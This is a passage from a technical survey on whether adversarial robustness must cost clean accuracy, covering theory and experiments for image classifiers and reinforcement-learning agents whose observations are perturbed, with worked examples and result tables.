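An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε raised to the power 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, d is 3,072, so this quantity is almost 1 at any usual budget and the bound is uninformative. In the new result, the exponent of ε doesn't depend on d, but the constant still does, and nobody knows its size for photographs.

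The proof assumes that both classes occur near the boundary, and that one becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from it. It therefore applies to overlapping classes, rather than the separated ones in Yang and colleagues' proof. It doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' task, because the strong feature in that task takes only two values and so has no continuous distribution.

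Two boundaries can also be close together and differ widely in error rate. Suppose a boundary moves by 0.1, and 20% of all inputs lie in the strip it crosses. If nine in ten of those now get the wrong label, the classifier loses 18 points of clean accuracy and gains 2, for a net drop of 16. If only 0.02% of inputs lie in the strip, the same move lowers accuracy by less than 0.02 points. The bound doesn't limit robust error either. Even when the two boundaries coincide, an attacker can cause a misclassification on every input within reach of them.

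Morris and colleagues extend the result to finite samples, but the number of examples their theorem requires grows exponentially with d. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ignoring constants, that number has roughly 7,000 digits. Fewer examples may well be enough in practice, but the theorem guarantees nothing about classifiers trained on any real collection of photographs.

### Changes that alter the true class

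The discussion so far assumes that the attacker's changes don't alter the true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied changes that do. An ordinary adversarial example exploits a model that is too sensitive and changes its answer although the picture still shows the same thing. A model can also be too invariant, keeping its answer when the picture has been changed to show something else.

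To make pictures of the second kind, Tramèr and colleagues started with handwritten digits from MNIST. For each digit, they found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the picture towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

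| ℓ∞ budget | Successful, automatic | Successful, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network is proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set at a perturbation budget of 0.4. On the hand-altered digits, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label, even when someone has turned a three into a five.

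Robust training made this problem worse. People relabelled some of the digits that had been altered automatically with a budget of 0.3. An undefended network gave the new label to 33% of these, and an adversarially trained network gave it to none. The number of digits was small, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same tendency across networks trained with a range of budgets. An attacker who can change what a picture shows may therefore do better against an adversarially trained network than against an undefended one.

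This exposes a gap in the argument from separation. The closest MNIST training images of different digits are 0.737 apart, so a budget of 0.3 is safe by Yang and colleagues' criterion. Yet people saw a different digit in about a quarter of the pictures altered within that budget. The measured distance doesn't reflect these pictures because MNIST contains only centred, tidied digits and would never include the altered ones, however large it grew. A classifier built from distances to the dataset's classes would give these pictures their original labels and count as perfectly robust.

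Tramèr and colleagues didn't test people at the smaller MNIST budget of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used. For CIFAR-10, the measured distances would allow budgets up to about 27/255, but Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people.

In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled the 2,629 test pictures that fooled the leading CIFAR-10 model when altered within the usual budget of 8/255. By the study's criteria, 727 of these no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of the 727, most of the human labellers chose the same wrong class as the model. Leaving out the 727 raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. A better classifier could in principle avoid the remaining errors, which affect about a fifth of the pictures kept.

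One remedy is to let the budget vary from picture to picture. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) points out that a single large budget lowers accuracy where classes are close, while a single small one gives up robustness where they are far apart. In the one-dimensional task with a gap of 0.2, an input at 0.1 can change by only 0.1 before it crosses the midpoint, but an input at 1.1 can change by 1.1.

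*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) turns this into a definition of robustness. It requires a classifier's prediction to stay the same only within the largest region around each input where the Bayes classifier's prediction doesn't change. The Bayes classifier then makes no robust errors beyond its clean ones, so the trade-off disappears by definition. But nobody knows the Bayes classifier for photographs, so the size of the region around each picture has to be estimated from data. Changing the distance measure doesn't avoid the problem, since Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

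## Robust training with too few examples or too small a model

Robust training can lower clean accuracy even when some classifier is both accurate and robust, because training has to find that classifier from a limited number of examples, and the network has to be large enough to represent it. Yang and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 networks did far better under attack on their training pictures than on new ones, which suggests a shortage of examples.

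### A staircase that needs many examples

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents a task in which only a shortage of examples can cause the trade-off. Each input is a number, and the correct output is that number rounded to the nearest integer, plus random noise. Nearly all inputs are integers, and the attacker can move an input up or down by a fixed amount smaller than one half. The ideal rule is a staircase, flat around every integer, so it is both accurate and robust.

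With 40 training examples, ordinary training finds a sloping straight line. The line is about right at every whole number, including those missing from the training set, and is wrong only on the rare inputs in between. Robust training has to keep the output flat around each example. It produces an uneven staircase that fits the examples but does badly elsewhere, so its clean error is higher. With 25,000 examples, every whole number occurs in the training set, and robust training has the lower clean error because it also gets the inputs in between right. A failed search can't explain the result, because the training problem is convex and an optimiser can always find the best solution.

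Robust training does harm here because the robust rule is more complicated than the ordinary one. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the correct output the same for every input, robust training gave lower clean error than ordinary training at every sample size. It also lowered clean error on MNIST, most of all with few examples. Tsipras and colleagues had found the opposite on MNIST, and Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the difference to the starting values of the network's parameters.

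### How a correct example can raise the error

The same thing can happen in linear regression, where every step is simple algebra. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an example with three inputs. Suppose the true rule is

y = 1·x₁ + 0·x₂ + 2·x₃

and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 2. Many sets of weights fit this example. Training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0, 0, 2).

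Now add a second example, (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight has moved towards its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. The average squared error on new inputs is

λ₁·(w₁ − 1)² + λ₂·w₂²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the average squares of x₁ and x₂, and the two inputs are uncorrelated. If x₂ is usually much larger than x₁, the mistake in the second weight matters more than the improvement in the first.

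| λ₁ | λ₂ | Error with one example | Error with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2.75 |

The general theorem also covers extra examples that are slightly altered copies of the originals, although the second example here isn't one. It assumes that the true rule is linear, that the outputs contain no noise, and that training picks the smallest weights that fit the data. Extra examples can't raise the clean error if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if there are enough varied examples to determine every weight.

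### Unlabelled pictures

Robust self-training reduces the accuracy lost to robust training without requiring more human labels. A developer first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures and uses it to label a large collection of unlabelled ones, then runs robust training on both sets. This helps because the ordinary classifier does well on typical inputs, and the unlabelled pictures show which inputs are typical.

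In the small example with λ₂ = 10, the method finds weights that fit both examples and keep predictions on unlabelled inputs as close as possible to those of the first rule. These weights are w₁ = 0.91 and w₂ = 0.09, and their error is 0.09, below both the original error of 1 and the error of 2.75. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and its robust error equals its clean error.

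On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 unlabelled pictures and tested with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
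| TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra pictures also helped the ordinary network, so each robust network should be compared with an ordinary one trained on the same pictures. Measured this way, the unlabelled pictures reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training from 7.9 to 4.6 points and the loss from TRADES from 11.2 to 6.7, a cut of about 40% in both cases. The labels from the ordinary classifier were essential. An earlier method that used the same pictures only to make the network's answers consistent under attack reached just 83.2% clean accuracy.

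Robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% when the attacker could rotate pictures by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to about a tenth of their width. Robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%.

Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the number of images grew. They expect it to close with enough data, but they are extrapolating from at most 50,000 labelled images. Even with 20 million synthetic images, the defended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench is 3.6 points less accurate than its undefended counterpart.

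### How many examples robustness takes

A shortage of examples can also limit robust accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes that follow spherical normal distributions in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. The length of θ is about √d, so each of its coordinates is about 1 in size. The standard deviation in each coordinate can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

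Suppose d = 10,000, each coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results and uses the average as its weights. After one example, the weights are mostly noise, yet the classifier labels about 99.99% of new inputs correctly. The noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in a new input, so their products largely cancel when summed over 10,000 coordinates.

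An attacker who knows the weights can prevent this cancellation by moving every coordinate against its weight, so that all the noise in the weights counts against the classifier. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attack has roughly these effects:

| Training examples | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

If d rises to 160,000 and the noise doubles to 10, one example still gives high clean accuracy, but the same learner needs about four times as many examples as before to be robust. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to ε²·√d is enough for 99% robust accuracy when the budget ε is between about d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.

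They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. If the centre is drawn at random from a normal distribution, and the number of examples is below a constant times ε²·√d / log d, then any algorithm's expected robust error is almost 50%, about as bad as guessing. With so few examples, the learner gets only a weak estimate of each coordinate of the centre. If every coordinate of that estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from an input, and the learner then has no information to tell the two classes apart. The same change works against every algorithm trained on those examples, which is another possible reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

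The theorem depends on how the data are distributed. In a second task, every input value is +1 or −1, and each agrees with its class slightly more than half the time. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds each value to +1 or −1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is enough for robust accuracy too. Because MNIST pictures are nearly black and white, Schmidt and colleagues tried adding a fixed thresholding layer to networks trained on them. The layer greatly reduced the number of examples a network needed to be robust. At a budget of 0.1, it gave nearly the best robustness known at the time, even without adversarial training. It made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, where colours and shades matter.

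On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. The theory suggests this pattern, though it doesn't predict the numbers for real photographs.

Wang and colleagues prove that in the task with normal distributions, a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d closes the gap between clean and robust error. Their training method for photographs uses altered copies of the labelled pictures instead of new ones, though the copies add less information.

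### Classifiers that are too simple

Rounding also shows how a trade-off can come from the type of classifier, however much data there is. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, considers inputs of +1 or −1 that each match the label with probability 0.51. The paper's "simple" classifiers are linear, meaning they output the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs.

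With 40,000 inputs, the plain sum averages 800 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000 and make its sign almost always wrong. A linear classifier that uses only one input is safe from this attack, but it is right only 51% of the time. A vote among three inputs is right 51.5% of the time, but it stays right under the attack only when all three inputs are right, which happens 13% of the time. Nakkiran proves that a trade-off of this kind holds for every linear classifier that gives each input a weight of 0 or 1. A classifier that rounds its inputs before adding them does not have this trade-off.

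Rounding adds little computation, so Nakkiran built a second task in which robustness requires far more. The input is a string z of n zeros and ones, plus one extra number. The label is g(z), where g is a function that takes exponentially long to compute, and the extra number is 0 or ε depending on the label. An ordinary classifier can read the label off the extra number. An attacker with a budget of ε can erase that information, leaving computing g(z) as the only way to find the label. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but it needs exponentially more computation than the ordinary one.

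As Nakkiran says, such hard functions are unlikely to occur in nature. A milder version needs only a function that is too hard for networks of a certain size. In either version, the robust inputs contain all the information in the fragile clue, so a powerful enough classifier can avoid the trade-off, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' task. Nakkiran assumes that a powerful enough classifier could also avoid it on photographs, because people seem to classify them robustly. Morris and colleagues treat their own bound, which covers every possible classifier, as a counterpart to Nakkiran's argument.

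### Smooth fitting and the number of parameters

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) estimates how much larger a robust model has to be. A model generally needs about n parameters to fit n examples exactly, and about n·d to fit them smoothly, where d is the number of values in each input.

They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which the output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. If a classifier gives an output of +1 for a picture, no change shorter than 1/L can bring the output down to zero and flip the label. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the theorem for a model with p parameters is

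L ≥ c · √(n·d / p)

where c depends on how closely the model fits the training data. For 60,000 pictures with 784 pixels each, the size of MNIST, a model with 60,000 parameters has an L of at least 28c. Only at about 47 million parameters does the lower bound fall to c.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The parameters have a limited size, and the model's output changes smoothly with them.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function gives nearly the same output for almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are an example.
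- The labels contain noise, and the model fits the training data more closely than the noise allows for.

The proof starts with a single smooth function chosen without looking at the data. Its output is nearly constant, so the probability that it matches n labels that are randomly +1 or −1 is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of these to have a good chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

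Bubeck and Sellke compare this with networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained against attacks on MNIST. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, the level of random guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows, so using the pixel count for d would overstate it. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters, which is roughly the right range.

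"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that robust ImageNet models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the defended networks of the time. The paper calls this reasoning highly speculative, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the effective dimension of the data. One study it cites puts that dimension at about 40 for ImageNet. Multiplied by the paper's figure of 14 million images, this would require only about 560 million parameters, which some networks already had.

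The law also covers only part of what robust accuracy measures. A large L means that the output changes steeply somewhere, but not necessarily near any real picture. The law doesn't apply if training stops before the model fits the noise. It also describes errors on the training data, whereas robust accuracy counts errors on new pictures. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses this last gap by proving that a sufficiently smooth function that fits the noise must have a higher error under attack on new inputs than on its training inputs.

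Other papers have relaxed the assumption about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives the same bound for some distributions with more extreme values, under an extra condition on the model's capacity. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption, but its bound for arbitrary data is only of order n^(1/d). For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this bound is almost uninformative for photographs.

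### Larger networks and more computing power

If small models are part of the problem, larger models should be more robust when trained against an attacker. This contradicts the idea that simpler models resist attack better. With ordinary training, a large network could still rely on the fragile clue in Nakkiran's second task. The prediction is also about model size, not the complexity of the training algorithm, so it doesn't indicate whether A2C or PPO produces the more robust agent when both train the same network.

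Studies of adversarial training at different scales support the prediction, but the gains are small for the computing power they require. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with 36 to 266 million parameters. The best robust accuracy at each level of compute rose in proportion to compute to the power 0.01. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.02, enough to raise 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute.

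Data and model size had to grow together. The choice of loss and other training details made a large difference without synthetic images, but with a million of them, these choices mattered less and network size mattered more.

Bartoldson and colleagues made this more precise with networks of 6 to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million synthetic pictures. They fitted the loss, which combines clean and attacked performance, with the formula

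loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains however large they are. When the synthetic pictures are good, the best use of ten times the compute is to make both the network and the dataset about three times as large. When the pictures are poor, more of the compute should go into the network.

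By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and 70.7% robust accuracy, was too large for its data. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.6% robust accuracy and 93.1% clean accuracy. A bigger network is therefore not always better when compute is limited. They reached their record of 73.7% robust accuracy by increasing network size, data and compute together.

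The remaining term, E, produces their predicted ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. People in their small labelling study would average a similar 90.5% on the altered pictures if they correctly labelled every picture that the network did. This match supports the ceiling less than it seems to, because the attack altered the pictures to fool the network, not people. The figure for people rises to 96.5% when pictures that no longer clearly showed their original class are excluded. Much of the ceiling therefore comes from how far the attack was allowed to alter the pictures, not from a limit on classifiers.

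Scale has helped more on ImageNet. The billion-parameter transformer in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* has 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 11.4 points above the previous record, and its clean accuracy is higher than the 78.8% for the most robust ImageNet model that Bunzel took from RobustBench. A smaller version has the same clean accuracy and 69.8% robust accuracy, so most of the gain came before the last increase in size.

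Some evidence also comes from text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes adversarial training of spam filters built from Pythia, a family of language models in many sizes. The goal was to cut the attacker's success rate to 10% while keeping clean accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. Larger models reached this goal with less adversarial training compute relative to their original training compute. No model reached it when the adversarial training used a weaker attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) adds that attackers can also spend more compute, so a larger model's advantage in a test with a fixed attack may not last.

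## Agents whose observations are attacked: can the best policy also be robust?

Some classification tasks allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and others provably don't. The same is true of tasks for agents. Whether one policy can achieve the highest possible return both with and without an attack depends mostly on whether the attacker can make two situations that call for different actions look alike.

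### An attacker who changes only what the agent sees

Zhang and colleagues, who gave the example of the car with a false GPS reading, also supplied the usual mathematical description of these attacks. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent whose actions determine its rewards and affect which state comes next. Their state-adversarial version adds an attacker that, in state s, picks an observation ν(s) from a set B(s), such as everything within the perturbation budget of s. The agent acts as if ν(s) were the true state, but the reward and the next state depend only on its action and on s.

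The attacker knows the policy and tries to minimise the return. For a fixed policy, finding the strongest attacker is an ordinary decision problem in which the attacker's actions are the observations it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. A single attacker is therefore strongest from every starting state, and it never needs to act at random. Finding the best policy against such an attacker is harder.

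### Two states that an attacker can swap

Suppose an agent makes a single decision. The state is L or R with equal probability. The agent receives a reward of 1 for moving left in state L or right in state R, and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Clean return | Attacked return if the attacker can swap the states | Attacked return if the states are too far apart to swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the observation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
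| Follow it 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ignore it and toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the attacker can swap the states, no policy earns more than 0.5 under attack, and a policy that earns c > 0.5 without attacks earns exactly 1 − c under attack. Longer training or a larger network can't remove this trade-off. If the attacker swaps the states in fewer than half of all decisions, always following the observation earns the most on average.

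When the states are too far apart to swap, the conflict disappears, because following the observation is best with or without an attacker.

### No policy need be best in every state

An ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is best from every starting state, and this policy doesn't need to randomise. Zhang and colleagues proved that neither fact carries over to the state-adversarial version. Their counterexample has three states in a ring, S₁, S₂ and S₃. The agent can stay where it is or move on to the next state. It earns 1 for leaving S₁ and 1 for staying in S₂ or S₃, and otherwise nothing. Each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of 100. The attacker can show any state in place of any other. (The paper's printed list of transitions contradicts its own returns, which fit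 these rules.)

| Policy | Clean return from S₁ / S₂ / S₃ | Attacked return from S₁ / S₂ / S₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Toss a coin every time | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
| Always stay | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 / 33.0 / 33.3 | 33.7 / 33.0 / 33.3 |

The first policy has the highest clean return, but the attacker can make it choose the wrong action every time by showing S₂ when the agent is in S₁, and S₁ when it is anywhere else. The same attack works on every policy that stays after some observations and moves after others. The only other policies without randomness are the last two in the table, and each does worse than the coin toss from at least one state.

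No policy is best from every state. To be best from S₂ and S₃, a policy would have to earn 100, as "always stay" does, and that requires staying at every step, whatever the attacker shows. But always staying earns nothing from S₁, where the coin toss earns 50.

This result covers only policies that react to the current observation. An agent with a memory can do better in the same example. It could choose once, at random, whether to move zero, one or two times, and then stay permanently. It would end in S₂ or S₃ two times out of three, and its return would be about 66 from every starting state, whatever the attacker did. An agent that also saw its rewards could stay once and move on if it earned nothing. It would earn 99 from S₁ and 100 from the other two states. Even then, no policy is best from every state, because the right first action differs, but the conflict now involves only one point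 of return. Zhang and colleagues mention policies with memory as future work.

A weaker goal is to maximise the worst-case return averaged over the starting states. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves that some policy always achieves this in games with finitely many states and actions. The agent can then accept a poor result from one state in exchange for good results from others. If the three states in the ring are equally likely at the start, always staying averages 66.7 under attack and beats the coin toss. A policy that is most robust in this sense may still have a much lower clean return than the clean-optimal policy, which earns 100 in the ring.

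### When attacks never change the best action

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, reply that conflicts like these are rare in realistic tasks. The best action in state s is the action a that maximizes Q*(s, a), the highest return an agent can still achieve after taking a in s. Their consistency assumption is that every observation the attacker may show in state s has the same best action as s.

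Under this assumption, the policy with the highest clean return is also the most robust one:

1. In state s the agent sees some other state s′ and takes the best action for s′.
2. By assumption, this is also the best action for s. The attack changes nothing, so attacked return equals clean return.
3. No policy can do better under attack, because an agent acting on false observations can't earn more than the highest possible clean return.

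The assumption requires states with different best actions to lie more than ε apart, so it plays the same role for agents as class separation does for pictures. Taken literally, this is very demanding, because all the states in a chain with steps no longer than ε must have the same best action. If such chains connect all the states, one action is best everywhere and the agent doesn't need to observe anything.

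Li and colleagues accept that some states break the assumption, but argue that these are a negligible share. They prove that every such state lies within ε of either a tie, where two actions are equally good, or a point where Q* jumps. They put the volume of these states at around ε^d, where d is the number of values that describe a state. This would be tiny for any realistic task, but their proof of the estimate requires Q* to be continuous and the number of ties to be finite. There are usually infinitely many ties, because they form a boundary between the region where one action is best and the region where another is.

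Suppose the states fill a square with sides of length 1, and the best action is different in the left and right halves. The exceptions then form a strip of width 2ε down the middle. With ε = 0.01, the strip covers 2% of the square, while the area within ε of a single tied state would cover only 0.03%. The exceptions can make up a far larger share of states when the best action depends slightly on each of many values. If a state consists of 10,000 independent values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the best action depends on the sign of their average, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 can flip that sign in 99.7% of states. The averaging classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' task failed for the same reason.

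*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, drops the assumption and restricts the attacker instead. In this "intrinsic" state-adversarial process, the attacker may show only observations with the same best action as the true state. In Zhang and colleagues' ring, the attacker could swap S₂ and S₃ but could not swap either with S₁, and the clean-optimal policy would keep its return of 100. The trade-off then disappears by definition, much as it does for classifiers when perturbations are not allowed to change the correct label. Real attackers are not bound by this restriction, so the theorem is useful only to the extent that the excluded attacks hardly matter.

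### Evidence from four Atari games

Li and colleagues (2024) support their assumption directly with sample frames from three Atari games in which an attack leaves the best action unchanged. They don't count how often this happens, which would be difficult because nobody knows Q* for these games. Their training results are better evidence. They trained deep Q-networks, which estimate Q* and take the action with the highest estimate, both in the ordinary way and with their own robust method, CAR-DQN. The attacked return in the table is the lower of the returns under two attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255.

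| Game | Ordinary training, clean / attacked | CAR-DQN, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 / 0 | 1,356 / 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 / 0 | 49,500 / 48,050 |

Robust training lowered the clean return only on Freeway, by about 2%. On Pong, the robustly trained agent scored 21, the highest possible score, with and without attack, so the best policy can also be robust for that game and attack budget. An agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' earlier method also scored 21 in both conditions, and the evidence for its robustness goes beyond failed attacks. Li and colleagues report a mathematical guarantee that, in 100% of frames to the nearest tenth of a percent, no permitted change to the observation would alter the agent's action.

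But 1/255 is a single brightness step. Moving the ball on the screen changes some pixels by much more than that, so it isn't surprising that such a small attack doesn't change the best action. The results provide little evidence about larger budgets, or about robots whose sensors return a few numbers and for which a small error can matter.

Ordinary agents with a perfect clean score lose every point under attack in these games, even though the clean-optimal policy may be robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training, which keeps the average error of the estimated Q* small but allows large errors in small regions. Suppose the states fill the interval from 0 to 1, and the agent picks the wrong action only in slivers 0.00001 wide, one every 0.01. The agent is wrong in just 0.1% of states, so its clean return may barely fall, but an attacker who can shift the observed state by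 0.005 can move it into a sliver from anywhere. Li and colleagues construct a task in which an estimate with an arbitrarily small average error can be fragile in almost every state, while an estimate with a small maximum error is fragile only near the boundary between actions. CAR-DQN therefore trains on the worst permitted change to each frame and gives more weight to frames with larger errors.

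An optimal policy can therefore be robust even though ordinary agents are fragile. Li and colleagues' later experiments with simulated robots suggest that training may not find such a policy.

### What a sequence of decisions adds

A classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect its answers on others, but an agent's mistake can affect everything that happens afterward. If an attacker fools a classifier on 1% of pictures, the classifier still gets the other 99% right. If an attacker has a 1% chance of causing a fatal mistake at each of 100 steps, the agent survives all 100 only about 37% of the time.

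Zhang and colleagues put a limit on this effect. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in a true state and in any observation the attacker may show there. (This distance is the most by which the probability of any set of actions can differ.) The attacker can then lower the return by at most

2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

where R is the largest reward in absolute value and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the limit is about 19,800 · D. If rewards can't be negative, the return itself lies between 0 and 100, so the guarantee is useful only if D is below about 0.005. In other words, the attacker must be unable to shift the action probabilities by more than half a percentage point. The bound allows for a chain of events in which one wrong action leads to a bad state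 and the bad state to many lost rewards, and most tasks are more forgiving.

Mistakes can also do little harm. Suppose Q* changes by at most K per unit of distance between states. If an agent follows the clean-optimal policy but sees a state up to ε away from the true one, each action it chooses loses at most 2Kε, because a small change can mislead it only into an action that is nearly as good as the best one. Over the whole episode it loses at most 2Kε/(1 − γ), or 200Kε when γ = 0.99. For example, an agent balancing a pole spends most of its time close to the point where the best push switches from left to right, so it constantly breaks the consistency assumption, but a slightly mistimed push does little harm. This argument fails where Q* jumps, such as beside a cliff.

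Actions also determine what the agent will observe next. An attacker who causes one wrong action can lead the agent into states it never met in training, where it may act badly without further interference. The agent can also protect itself by choosing which states it visits. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car whose planned route passes close to a wall. Suppose the route past the wall is worth 10, the long way round is worth 8, and a false position reading beside the wall causes a crash worth 0.

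| Route | Clean return | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|
| Past the wall | 10 | 0 |
| The long way round | 8 | 8 |

A classifier has to label whatever picture it receives, but the car can avoid the place where a false reading is dangerous, and it loses only 2 points by doing so.

This example also shows that agents have nothing quite like a label, because the right turn at the start depends on whether someone will falsify the readings later. Some defences treat a trained agent's actions as correct labels and apply methods designed for classifiers. Here, the "correct" label would be the route past the wall, and a copy that followed it perfectly under attack would still drive to the most dangerous place. Adding attacked observations to the training data has not worked well either. Zhang and colleagues cite an early attempt on Pong that raised the return under attack only from −21 to −5.

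### Robustness within a fixed loss of return

Where the two goals do conflict, a developer can decide in advance how much clean return to give up. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this. "Lexicographic" means that the goals have a strict order. The agent first has to come within a set tolerance of the highest clean return, and training then looks for the most robust policy among those that do.

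Their setting replaces the attacker with random noise, which shows the agent state y with some fixed probability when the true state is x. They measure robustness by regret, the clean return minus the return under noise, and call a policy maximally robust if its regret is zero. They prove that four sets of policies fit inside one another, from smallest to largest:

- policies that ignore the observation and use the same action probabilities everywhere;
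- policies whose action probabilities stay the same after averaging over the noise, such as a policy that acts alike in all the states that the noise can confuse;
- policies whose actions may change under noise, but only to actions that are worth the same on average;
- all maximally robust policies, including those that noise would harm only in states the agent never reaches.

Whether a policy belongs to the first set does not depend on the noise or the task, so a developer who knows nothing about the noise can still make an agent more robust by pushing it towards a constant policy. But when Jarne Ornia and colleagues included the robustness goal from the start of training, many agents settled on a constant policy that never solved the task. They therefore let the agents learn for a third of the training time before adding the goal.

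After that, the method penalises differences between the action probabilities for true and noisy observations. If the clean return falls below the permitted level, training puts more weight on reward again. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this finds the policy with the smallest penalty among those within the tolerance, provided the underlying algorithm, such as A2C or PPO, would have converged to the best return. If that algorithm finds only a local optimum, the proof guarantees only a locally optimal result.

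They tested the method on three small grid worlds in which the agent must avoid lava or moving obstacles. The grid encodes objects as whole numbers from 0 to 9, and uniform noise could shift each number by up to 2 (1.5 in LavaCrossing), enough to make one object resemble another. Each table cell gives the median return over ten training runs, first without noise and then with it. SA-PPO is Zhang and colleagues' robust version of PPO.

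| World | PPO | SA-PPO | Lexicographic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| LavaCrossing | 0.95 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.91 / 0.23 | 0.91 / 0.45 | 0.91 / 0.77 |

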